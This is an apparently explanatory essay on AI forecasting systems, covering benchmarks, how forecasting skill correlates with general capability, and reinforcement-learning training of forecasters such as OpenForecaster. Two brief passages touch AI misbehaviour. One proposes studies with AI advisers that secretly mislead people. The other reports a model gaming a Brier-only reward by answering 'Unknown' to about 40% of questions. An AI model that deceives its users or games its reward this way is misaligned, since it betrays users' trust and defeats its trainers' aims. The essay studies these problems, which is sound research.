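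Metaculus has evidence that computing power can replace some of what a scaffold does. It tested eight models at two settings, and all eight did better at the setting that let them reason for longer before answering. GPT-5.1 gained 6.8 points per question, within the range of gains from the best scaffolds in fall 2025. Metaculus also found that prompt wording matters less with stronger models. Scaffold developers can use longer reasoning too, but each improvement of this kind leaves less for the scaffold to correct.

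xAI and Google DeepMind have already entered ForecastBench. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to make models better at searching the web and at long tasks, and Finnveden advised people working on forecasting to leave those problems to the companies. Alexander thinks the startups' methods are easy to copy and expects large AI companies to copy them. Liang's win supports his view, since one person with a small budget beat companies that had spent years on the problem. Private data is harder to copy and might let a startup keep an advantage, but that advantage would be in access to information rather than in forecasting.

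A more accurate forecaster for short-range questions therefore does badly on both tests. Finnveden was more hopeful about projects that turn computing power into data or measurements, such as automatic question writing, which would produce more material for training and testing as computing got cheaper. He worried that the models of 2024 weren't good enough to write the questions. Current models seem to be, but that also means AI companies can easily do this work themselves.

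His proposals for pastcasting look more durable. Hiding later information from a model depends on knowing when each web page was written, and more computing power doesn't reveal that. An article with an old date may contain later edits. Labeling a new page as old is worse than the reverse, because the model may see the answer instead of just losing a little information.

Finnveden suggested training models on text in the order people wrote it. Developers could save a copy of the model at each stage and get a series of forecasters trained only on text up to 2015, 2016 and so on. It isn't clear whether this would make the models worse at other things. For example, developers often train a model on the same text more than once, and they would have to choose between repeating old text right away and mixing the repeats in with text from later years. They also have to decide on the order before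 an expensive training run begins, so somebody needs to test this on small models first. AI companies have little commercial reason to do so, which makes it a good project for a charity.

Finnveden saw some value even in work that doesn't last, because the people who do it learn skills they can use on later models. He also wanted some of the work to happen inside AI companies, where it could continue if outside groups fell too far behind.

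### Conditional questions

Most questions in these contests are about whether a single event will happen within a few months. People choosing a policy usually need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a recession is if the government raises tariffs and if it doesn't.

Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch all offer conditional forecasts, but accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which they seemed not to fully understand. In November 2026, the institute's researchers told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They still thought AI was worse than the best superforecasters on these questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They were preparing a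 new benchmark.

Conditional questions are slow to score because a forecast only counts if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, a researcher has to ask 1,000 questions to get about 100 results. The question about tariffs is even harder to score because it needs two forecasts, and whichever way the government decides, one of them will never resolve.

If AI systems make poor conditional forecasts because they misunderstand the question, better general models will probably fix much of the problem, and a specialized scaffold may not be useful for long. A benchmark would stay useful longer, but researchers would have to keep adding questions, because the answers to old ones will end up in new models' training data.

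### Causal questions

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone making a decision. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak before an election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 20% chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 70% chance of being in recession the next year, and a strong one has a 20% chance.

In this example, the election has no effect on the economy. But the chance of a recession is 60% if the opposition wins and 30% if it loses, because the opposition tends to win when the economy is already weak. A voter who chose a party based on these correct forecasts would be making a mistake.

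The voter should instead compare cases in which the economy starts out the same. A weak economy has a 70% chance of recession under either party, so the false effect disappears. Alexander suggests an AI could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a program. He reports that at least one company does something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

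This method depends on choosing the right factors. If the AI leaves out an important one, the false effect may remain. It can also include factors it should leave out. A tariff might cause a recession partly by raising prices, and a forecaster who compares only cases with the same prices afterwards will miss that part of the effect. Either mistake is hard to detect from real outcomes, because nobody can rerun the year without the tariff. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore starting with a computer strategy game, which researchers can replay with one change.

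Causal forecasting is easy to sell because businesses want to know the effects of their own decisions, so industry will keep working on it. FutureSearch added it as a feature soon after Alexander sent the company a draft of his July essay. But causal forecasts are hard to check, and industry has less reason to pay for public tests that could show its tools don't work.

### Long-range questions

The contests provide very little evidence about forecasts more than a year ahead. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved by May 2026, and a Cup lasts four months. ForecastBench includes longer-range questions, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that most of those resolved so far have the shortest horizons.

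Better human forecasters can predict further ahead. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Alexander mentions one study of much longer forecasts, over 25 years, but it also tested only people. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better than AI over periods of years, though good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

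Models trained only on old text could provide a test much sooner. A model trained on nothing from the last 30 years could forecast those 30 years in an afternoon. There may not be enough old text to train a capable model, so developers might have to add text written by other models. Those models would have been trained on recent text, so their output could easily leak information about recent events.

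Finnveden's other approach was to apply lessons from forecasts of one to twelve months, such as whether analogies with past events usually help, to long-range forecasts. He wanted some of the experiments behind these lessons to use AI advisers that secretly tried to mislead people. If people accepted terrible forecasts from these advisers, nobody should rely on an AI's long-range advice without some other reason to trust it.

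This kind of work does better on Finnveden's two tests than anything else in forecasting. More computing power can't make 20-year forecasts resolve sooner, and traders have little reason to pay for forecasts that take so long to resolve. However, lessons from forecasting over months might not apply to forecasting over decades, and it would take decades to be sure.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The plan to develop forecasting early depends heavily on forecasts about AI itself. Rosenberg conceded that these have often been too low, and Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. One failure he cites is from the summer of 2026, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of that year.

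Some researchers don't think these failures show a flaw in the forecasters' methods. Events with a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time, and AI abilities tend to improve together, so these researchers see the long list of failures as closer to one large mistake than to many separate ones. Three such events would all happen only once in 8,000 tries if they were independent, but they might all happen once in 20 if they all depended on whether AI progress was generally fast.

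Others think AI is an unusual subject to forecast. Good forecasters normally start with how often something has happened before and make small adjustments. For AI, people may have done better by reasoning from a big idea, such as the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data. If so, a method that works well on elections could be consistently wrong about AI, and training a model on thousands of ordinary questions might reinforce the mistake.

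It is also unclear whom to trust instead. Alexander says AI experts, including people who worry about AI risk, have predicted AI's progress better than superforecasters have. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from its 2022 tournament. But those questions also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the result doesn't settle who is better at forecasting AI.

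Alexander asked researchers at the institute whether he could tell an AI forecaster to assume that powerful AI will arrive soon. They said this doesn't work, because the system raises all its estimates about AI without working out what would follow. He could instead ask for a conditional forecast, such as whether a policy would help if superintelligence arrived by 2030. But AI forecasters haven't been shown to answer conditional questions well, and whatever caused the earlier errors might affect these answers too.

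Alexander had to decide whether to trust such forecasts when he asked how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centers. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. People in his movement had recently put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided the question was probably too unusual for the systems to answer well, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views. He might be right, but he can't use any existing contest to check.

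For this plan, getting better at forecasting AI progress would be more useful than gaining a few extra points in the Metaculus Cup. AI companies will probably build their own forecasters of AI progress, since they have the best data on what their next models can do and strong reasons to plan ahead. They have less reason to publish the forecasts, especially if doing so would lead governments to restrict the companies. An independent forecaster could therefore still be valuable even if it were less accurate than the companies' own, because outsiders could use it to check the companies' claims.

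## How closely does forecasting skill follow general capability?

Whether anyone can build an independent forecaster without also advancing general AI depends partly on how closely forecasting skill is linked to general capability. Researchers have found that the models that do best on general tests usually also make the best forecasts, but the link is loose, and stronger models do worse on some questions about fast-growing quantities.

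### Comparing two rankings

Much of this research measures general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from scores on 59 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so researchers can compare models that never took the same tests.

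Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests more than text. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* doesn't list ForecastBench, so a correlation between ForecastBench and the index can't come from the index including ForecastBench scores.

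The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and compares only their order. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Capability index | Rank | Brier score | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 150 | 1 | 0.120 | 2 | 1 |
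| W | 148 | 2 | 0.125 | 3 | 1 |
| X | 145 | 3 | 0.115 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | 130 | 4 | 0.160 | 4 | 0 |
| Z | 115 | 5 | 0.200 | 5 | 0 |

If d is the difference in rank and n the number of models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Without the two weakest models, though, the correlation among the other three is −0.5. The 0.7 is mostly due to Y and Z being bad at everything, and it gives a buyer no reason to choose V over X. With only five models, shuffling the forecasting ranks at random would also produce a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

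Epoch AI warns about the same problem in real data. Models released years apart rank in much the same order on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover a long period tend to correlate. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, or 0.68 between pairs that tested different kinds of skill, such as math and coding. A forecasting benchmark would therefore need a correlation well below 0.7 to count as unusually independent of general capability.

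### Forecasting a simulated world

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Computer players run all the civilizations. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and give a language model a report of about 300 lines, with maps, a list of events, and figures for each civilization every five turns. In one game, a civilization named Komi had 19 cities, and one question was whether it would have more than 25 at turn 240. The software then plays the rest of the game and scores the forecasts.

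The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions about 11 games, covering seven dates from turn 90 to turn 270. The same reports also come with 2,310 questions that ask for a number. In pilot tests of causal forecasts, the researchers replayed saved games after switching a civilization's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold. Forecasts from all nine models became more accurate, on average, when the models learned of the change.

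Models can't look up the future of a Freeciv game and didn't see it in training, so the benchmark avoids leakage. But it tests what a model can do with a fixed set of facts, which leaves out the search for information that Schwarz of FutureSearch considers most of the work of forecasting.

Lee and colleagues compared the yes-or-no scores with the capability index and with the same models' scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. A positive number in the table means that models with better scores on the other measure also forecast Freeciv better.

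| Turns ahead | Correlation with the capability index (31 models) | Correlation with ForecastBench dataset questions (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.634 | 0.630 |
| 60 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| 90 | 0.420 | 0.334 |
| 120 | 0.338 | 0.241 |
| 150 | 0.294 | 0.172 |
| 180 | 0.456 | 0.361 |
| 210 | 0.560 | 0.477 |
| All | 0.479 | 0.431 |

ForecastBench has a correlation of 0.681 with the index across 23 models. Squaring this gives 0.46, so differences in general capability account for a little under half of the variation in forecasting ranks. A standard approximation gives 95% ranges of about 0.36 to 0.81 for the 0.634 correlation and 0.37 to 0.85 for the 0.681, so the samples are too small to show which benchmark is more closely tied to general capability.

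The correlation is weakest for forecasts 150 turns ahead, which were also the least accurate. Nine leading models averaged a Brier score of 0.287 at that range, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. If no model can forecast that far ahead, their ranking probably depends more on how far their probabilities are from 50% than on how well they can analyze the game.

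Some of the correlation may also come from how well models read the report rather than how well they forecast. Lee and colleagues included questions about turn 60 itself, whose answers are in the report, and performance on these also correlated with the index (0.551). But the nine leading models made almost no mistakes on them, so poor reading can't explain much of the difference between those models' forecasts.

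### The earlier trend with computing power

Before researchers used the capability index, they compared forecasting skill with training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models and found a correlation of −0.67 between Brier score and compute, meaning that models trained with more compute tended to make smaller errors. The p-value was 0.046, which for a correlation of that size implies that compute was known for only about nine of the models. Extending the trend suggested that a model would match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ calculations, with a very wide margin of error.

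AI systems have since probably reached that level, but this doesn't confirm the projection. The leading system in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* combines forecasts from several models and gathers its own information, while the projection was about the compute behind a single model. Extending the line to newer models would also be hard, because Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed models in the sample, including all those from 2026.

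The choice of score can also hide a relationship with compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examined this on a multiple-choice science test. When the score was the log of the probability a model gave the right answer, out of everything it could have written, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. When the score considered only the listed answers, the share fell to 40%. Converting those probabilities to Brier scores changed little. A modest correlation with a forecasting score could therefore hide a steadier underlying improvement.

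### Predicting people's survey answers

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of forecast, in which a language model predicted a person's 2019 survey answers from their earlier ones. The answers came from Americans' Changing Lives, a study that surveyed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019.

Among small models that shared a design and training data, training compute explained 88% of the variation in error. Ziems and colleagues then tested 35 larger open models from seven families. A composite of their scores on general benchmarks explained 60% of the variation in error.

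The correlation with forecasting skill varied widely across individual benchmarks. It was strongest, at 0.43, for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and which Ziems and colleagues treat as a measure of calibration. It was 0.36 for a test of general knowledge, 0.34 for one of following instructions, 0.10 for one of programming and 0.04 for one of multi-step reasoning. (These figures omit the minus sign, which appears because lower error means better forecasting.) If this pattern holds for world events, developers might improve forecasting through knowledge and calibration without making a model much better at coding. With 35 models, though, even the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 is only suggestive.

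These figures are also inconsistent. The composite captures 62% of the variation in the benchmarks. If no single benchmark has a correlation above 0.43 with the error, the composite's correlation can't exceed 0.43/√0.62, or about 0.55, and its r² can't exceed about 0.30, which is half the reported 60%. The two sets of figures may come from different groups of models. Until somebody explains the mismatch, it is safer to say that these forecasts improve with general capability than to rely on the 60%.

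The improvement is slow in any case. The best of the larger models got 65% of the answers right. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much compute, and that accuracy would level off at about 77% if the trend continued. They tested only base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These models couldn't search the web or reason at length, so these estimates don't apply to current AI forecasters.

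### Where stronger models forecast worse

On Freeciv questions that ask for a number, however, more capable models tended to make worse long-range forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had 28 models give five estimates for each quantity, ranging from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The correlation between accuracy and the capability index was 0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, but −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02) for forecasts 210 turns ahead. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the correlation was 0.45.

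The two kinds of question use different scoring rules. Merrill and colleagues scored the numeric forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz.

F(z) is the chance the forecaster gives to an outcome of z or less, y is the actual outcome, and the bracket equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula treats one forecast as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for every possible threshold, and adds up their Brier scores. A forecast that gives some probability to absurdly high numbers takes a small penalty at each of many thresholds.

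Suppose a disease has infected 1,000 people and is spreading fast. One model gives a 90% chance of fewer than 5,000 cases next month, and another gives a 90% chance of fewer than 100,000. Each forecast is penalized by a tenth of the gap if the outcome is below its 90% figure, and by nine tenths of the gap if the outcome is above it. If the outbreak slows and there are 2,000 cases, the lower forecast loses 300 points and the higher one loses 9,800. If there are 100,000 cases, the lower forecast loses 85,500 points and the higher one loses nothing. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the higher forecast has the smaller expected penalty only when the chance of the larger outbreak is above 10%. A single question about whether there will be more than 1,500 cases would barely separate the two models.

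Merrill and colleagues think stronger models recognize accelerating growth sooner and extend it further, so their forecasts are much worse when the growth stops. To test this, they simulated epidemics that grow exponentially and then decline after the government intervenes. For comparison, they made series that grow linearly and then fall suddenly. They also used records of real events.

| Data | Correlation between accuracy and capability |
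|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth followed by a fall | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation data because they knew growth had reversed, so these datasets are poor evidence of how often the problem occurs. The measles result is better evidence because it covers all 1,339 usable combinations of state and season, both mild and severe. The correlation for measles was +0.64 two weeks ahead and turned negative only for longer forecasts. Influenza grows less explosively, and its small positive correlation could easily be due to chance.

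In the main tests, the models received these series as bare numbers, with no description of what they measured. Adding context often helped. Naming the country and start date for the COVID-19 data raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles 20 weeks ahead, one sentence identifying the data as a communicable disease raised it from −0.50 to −0.08. A real user would normally give at least that much information, so the results for bare numbers probably overstate the problem.

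Hyperinflation was an exception. Naming the country and period didn't help, although four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize prices but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

On the Freeciv questions where decline was common, more capable models scored worse because their largest errors were much larger, but their upper estimates were better calibrated. Outcomes 210 turns ahead should have fallen below the models' 90th-percentile forecasts 90% of the time, but did so only 61% of the time. More capable models came closer to 90%. The size of the largest errors would matter to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare, while a trader betting on a single threshold might prefer the more capable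 model.

This could become a practical problem in forecasting AI progress. Spending on AI and the difficulty of the tasks it can complete have both grown rapidly, and nobody knows when the growth will slow. Human forecasters have tended to underestimate it. A strong model asked to extend the trend might overestimate it, and most current contests wouldn't reveal this because they mainly score yes-or-no questions.

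### What the correlations can't settle

Merrill and colleagues also separated causes more clearly by comparing the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with the version trained to follow instructions, at both 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. When the models forecast simulated epidemics 210 steps ahead, instruction training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Greater size also increased the error. Neither change did comparable damage when growth was linear. General training can therefore change how well a model forecasts, but the plan to develop forecasting first depends on whether work on forecasting changes general capability.

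A correlation across models can't show whether forecasting can improve without general capability improving too. The models differ in size, data, training methods and release date, and their developers mostly weren't trying to improve forecasting. ForecastBench found a correlation of 0.681 across 23 models. If a company gave all 23 the same scaffold and each one's forecasting score improved by the same amount, the correlation would still be 0.681, even though forecasting had improved and general capability hadn't. It would also be 0.681 if the company instead found a training method that raised both abilities by the same amount in every model.

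To test whether forecasting skill can improve separately from general capability, someone would have to train one copy of a model to forecast, leave another copy alone, and give both general tests. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) shows that the first step is possible, since training one base model with various accuracy rewards improved its Brier score on 965 new questions.

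A little over half of the variation in ForecastBench ranks remains unexplained, and some of this is noise. If forecasting scores from two separate sets of questions had a correlation of 0.7, and two versions of the capability index had a correlation of 0.95, then the observed correlation of 0.681 would imply a true one of 0.681/√(0.7 × 0.95), or about 0.84. Nobody seems to have published the correlation between question sets for ForecastBench, so it is hard to know how much of the unexplained variation is more than noise.

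Differences in test settings add more noise. The capability index uses each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, but GPT-5.1 and several Claude models ran without extended reasoning in the Freeciv tests. Their index scores may therefore overstate how capable they were in those tests.

Knowledge may account for another part. In the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 ForecastBench results, the best forecaster among general models was GPT-4.5, which ranks only tenth of 17 in a list of model capabilities by Ho and colleagues. Its broad knowledge could have made up for weaker reasoning, though ForecastBench may not have tested all nine models ranked above it. A model's training cutoff could matter too. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses 3,000 Polymarket questions to study how accuracy varies with the cutoff, the subject, and how much attention a market receives.

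There may also be a skill specific to forecasting. If Freeciv and ForecastBench had nothing in common except what the capability index measures, we would expect their scores to correlate at about 0.43 (0.634 × 0.681) at the shortest range. The actual correlation was 0.63. Across all ranges, the expected correlation is 0.33 and the actual one is 0.43. However, these correlations don't all come from exactly the same set of models, and the excess could reflect an ordinary skill such as reading tables of numbers well.

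How far forecasting can be advanced separately from general AI depends on why some models forecast better than others. If models differ mainly in how much they hedge, a formula can correct their forecasts without changing the models. If they differ in how much they know about the world, a forecasting company can add some of that knowledge through search, but may have to wait for a larger general model that has the rest.

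## Does training a model to forecast make it better at other things?

Developers can correct a model's hedging with a formula, but to improve its judgment they usually have to train it. The main method is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model according to how events turn out. One small model trained this way, OpenForecaster, also became better calibrated on science and general-knowledge questions unrelated to forecasting. There is much less evidence that the training improves reasoning, mathematics or coding, mainly because few developers of AI forecasters have published tests of these skills.

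### Turning old news into questions

Developers mostly train AI forecasters on past events that the models don't know about, as in pastcasting. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes building OpenForecaster this way from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

Few of the training questions came from forecasting sites. People have to write those questions, so there aren't enough of them, and most have yes-or-no answers. A model can often get a yes-or-no question right through bad reasoning, which the training then rewards. The aim was to use questions whose answers are much harder to guess, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025.

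The questions came from 248,321 articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025, about three quarters of them from Forbes and the Hindustan Times. One language model wrote three questions about each article, each with background, resolution rules and a short answer copied from the article. Another model then checked the questions.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Writing three questions per article | 744,963 |
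| Removing questions that the article doesn't clearly answer or that aren't about the future | 295,274 |
| Keeping the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewriting or removing questions that reveal their own answers | 150,500 |
| Removing questions with unsuitable answers, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Removing questions that resolved before 2024 | 52,183 |

The fourth step removed few questions but mattered a lot, because more than 40% of the questions at that point contained the answer in their own text. The Ukraine question would have had this problem if its background had mentioned Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko. Rewriting fixed about 90% of the affected questions, and a simple text search caught the rest.

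Chandak and colleagues tested the effect of filtering the questions by training three copies of the model. The copy trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. The copy trained on 30,000 questions that didn't leak their answers improved. The third copy trained on only 10,000 questions that had passed every check, and it improved more.

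The news that a forecaster reads can also leak the outcome. Even the order of search results can reflect later events, so Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly copies of news sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They gave the model only articles from at least a month before the question resolved. The answer can still leak if a newspaper reports an event several weeks late, because an earlier article may already contain it. They checked for late reports in their test questions but not in the training set, because of the cost.

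The whole dataset cost about $3,000 to make. Developers can therefore afford to make a fresh set for each new model.

### Rewarding a forecast

OpenForecaster gives one answer to each question and a probability q that the answer is right. A small language model judges whether the answer matches the real one, and the reward is

right answer: 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²]

wrong answer: −q².

The 1 at the start rewards accuracy. The rest is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better and a forecaster with no confidence in its answer gets 0.

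One of Chandak and colleagues' test questions was who would wear the yellow jersey after stage eight of the 2025 Tour de France. Before training, the model answered Jonas Vingegaard with a probability of 10%, which was wrong and would have scored −0.1², or −0.01. After training, it answered Tadej Pogačar with a probability of 60%, which was right and would have scored 1 + (1 − 0.4²), or 1.84.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question, and OpenForecaster generated eight per question. The table shows how GRPO would treat four invented answers to the Tour question. Their average reward is 0.71.

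| Answer | Probability | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogačar | 60% | 1.84 | +1.13 |
| Pogačar | 20% | 1.36 | +0.65 |
| Vingegaard | 10% | −0.01 | −0.72 |
| Vingegaard | 60% | −0.36 | −1.07 |

The software then adjusts the model's parameters so that the model is more likely to produce the first two answers, and the reasoning that led to them, and less likely to produce the other two. Nobody has to give the model examples of good reasoning about cycling.

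Chandak and colleagues also tried rewarding accuracy alone. A right answer earns 1 whether the model gives it a probability of 5% or 99%, so the reward doesn't encourage honest probabilities. The model's average Brier score fell below 0, which is worse than if it had given every answer a probability of 0%.

Rewarding only the Brier score caused a different problem. Suppose the model's best guess has a true chance c of being right. Its expected reward is

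c(2q − q²) − (1 − c)q² = 2cq − q².

The expected reward is highest when q equals c, where it is c². On a hard question, where the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, the model can expect at most 0.0025 for guessing. It gets 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, so it has almost no reason to come up with a guess. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions.

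Adding the reward for accuracy raises the expected reward for the 5% guess 21-fold, to c + c², or 0.0525. Giving the honest probability still maximizes the expected reward, because the added reward doesn't depend on q. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and was more accurate than with the Brier score alone.

### How well the small model forecasts

OpenForecaster correctly answered 33% of 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, which Chandak and colleagues drew from five news outlets. Its Brier score was better than that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model 15 times its size. It was more accurate than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, but less accurate than some other large models. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it did better than several larger models but clearly worse than gpt-oss-120b. All of these models are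 now old, so the results mainly show how much training can improve a small model.

The improvement didn't easily carry over even between types of forecasting question. In a separate experiment, training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised the model's score on such questions from −0.009 to 0.086, but didn't help it with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions helped with those but raised the open-ended score only to 0.004. The final version therefore trained on about 2,000 yes-or-no questions as well. Because training on one format helped so little with the other, we should be cautious about expecting forecasting training to help with programming.

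Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the model's forecasts about events up to 2028 were logically consistent. Their main text reports that violations fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but their detailed table gives average reductions of only 15% and 4%. The model did much better on questions about two events both happening. But violations of the simplest rule, that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, rose by 46% and 37% on the two measures. A model that had become much better at reasoning in general would probably not have got worse at this.

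### Tests outside forecasting

OpenForecaster's developers tested the model's calibration on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and MMLU-Pro (exam questions on many subjects). The model couldn't look anything up. Its calibration improved on all three.

In an appendix chart, Chandak and colleagues compare accuracy on general benchmarks before and after training, but they don't discuss the changes in their main text. They claim only that the improvement in calibration carries over. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, makes the same claim in its abstract.

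Better calibration is useful even when accuracy doesn't improve. The abstract of an earlier version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that the training reduced hallucinations (confident false statements) on SimpleQA. Chandak and colleagues suggest that software replace an answer with "I do not know" when the model's probability for that answer is below 10%. The user then sees fewer false answers, even though the model can't answer any more questions correctly.

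MMLU-Pro includes some mathematics, but none of these three benchmarks tests whether a model can write and debug software or complete a long task. Those are the abilities that people worried about spillover care about most.

### Better calibration or better reasoning?

The Brier score can be split into parts that help separate the two. Group together all the forecasts with the same stated probability, and let wₖ be the share of forecasts in group k, pₖ the stated probability, oₖ how often the events in that group happened, and ō how often all the events happened. Then

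Brier score = Σwₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σwₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term, reliability, measures poor calibration. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. The third depends only on the questions.

In the earlier example with two invented forecasters, A gave every event 33%, so A's reliability and resolution terms are both 0. B gave 80% to the events that happened and 20% to the rest, so B's reliability term is 0.040 and its resolution term is 0.222. Training B to make bolder forecasts would reduce its reliability term to 0 but leave its resolution term unchanged. Only training that raised A's resolution would give A useful foresight.

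In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, training improved the model's score only by lowering its confidence. The question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by July 30, 2025, and the answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with a probability of 85%. After 400 training steps, it gave South Korea 60%. After 800, its answer was still wrong, but it gave that answer only 30%, so its score rose from −0.72 before training to −0.09.

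Another example looks more like better reasoning. The question was who would give Harvard a week to produce records about its exchange visitor program, and the background mentioned directives from the Secretary of State. The untrained model named Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, because the articles were about her. By step 800 of training, the model had identified the mismatch between the articles and the background and correctly named Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State. Careful reading like this would help with many other tasks. But the developers picked both examples, and in others the trained model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

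Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, provide better evidence that calibration can change separately. The usual version of GRPO divides each answer's reward by how widely the rewards for that question vary. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are all close to 70%. If the event happens, raising a forecast slightly changes its Brier penalty at a rate of 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. If it doesn't, the rate is 2 × 0.7, or 1.4. These rates should differ, because they are what make an honest forecast the best one. Dividing by the spread cancels the difference, and the training pulls the model toward

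(0.7/0.6) / (0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4) = 84%.

At 84%, the same calculation gives an even higher target, so the model becomes more and more overconfident. Ye and colleagues trained copies of one model with and without this step. The step worsened the Brier score, mostly through the reliability term, while accuracy stayed about the same. OpenForecaster's training had also left it out.

### Three other trained forecasters

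Three projects from 2026 also trained models on real outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to forecast from news that software had already selected. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models that search the web and predict the next day's events. Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, searches an archive of dated news and forecasts each event at several points before it resolves.

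| Project | Model | Training questions | Reward | Tests outside forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster | Qwen3-8B | 52,183 open-ended, about 2,000 yes-or-no | Accuracy plus Brier score | Calibration and accuracy on general benchmarks |
| Future-as-Label | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 yes-or-no | Log score | None |
| FutureWorld | Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | Up to 500 yes-or-no a day for eight days | Brier score | None |
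| AlphaBet | GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) | 1,028 events, on 3,965 event dates | Brier score | None among the main results |

All four projects produced better forecasts. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from calibration.

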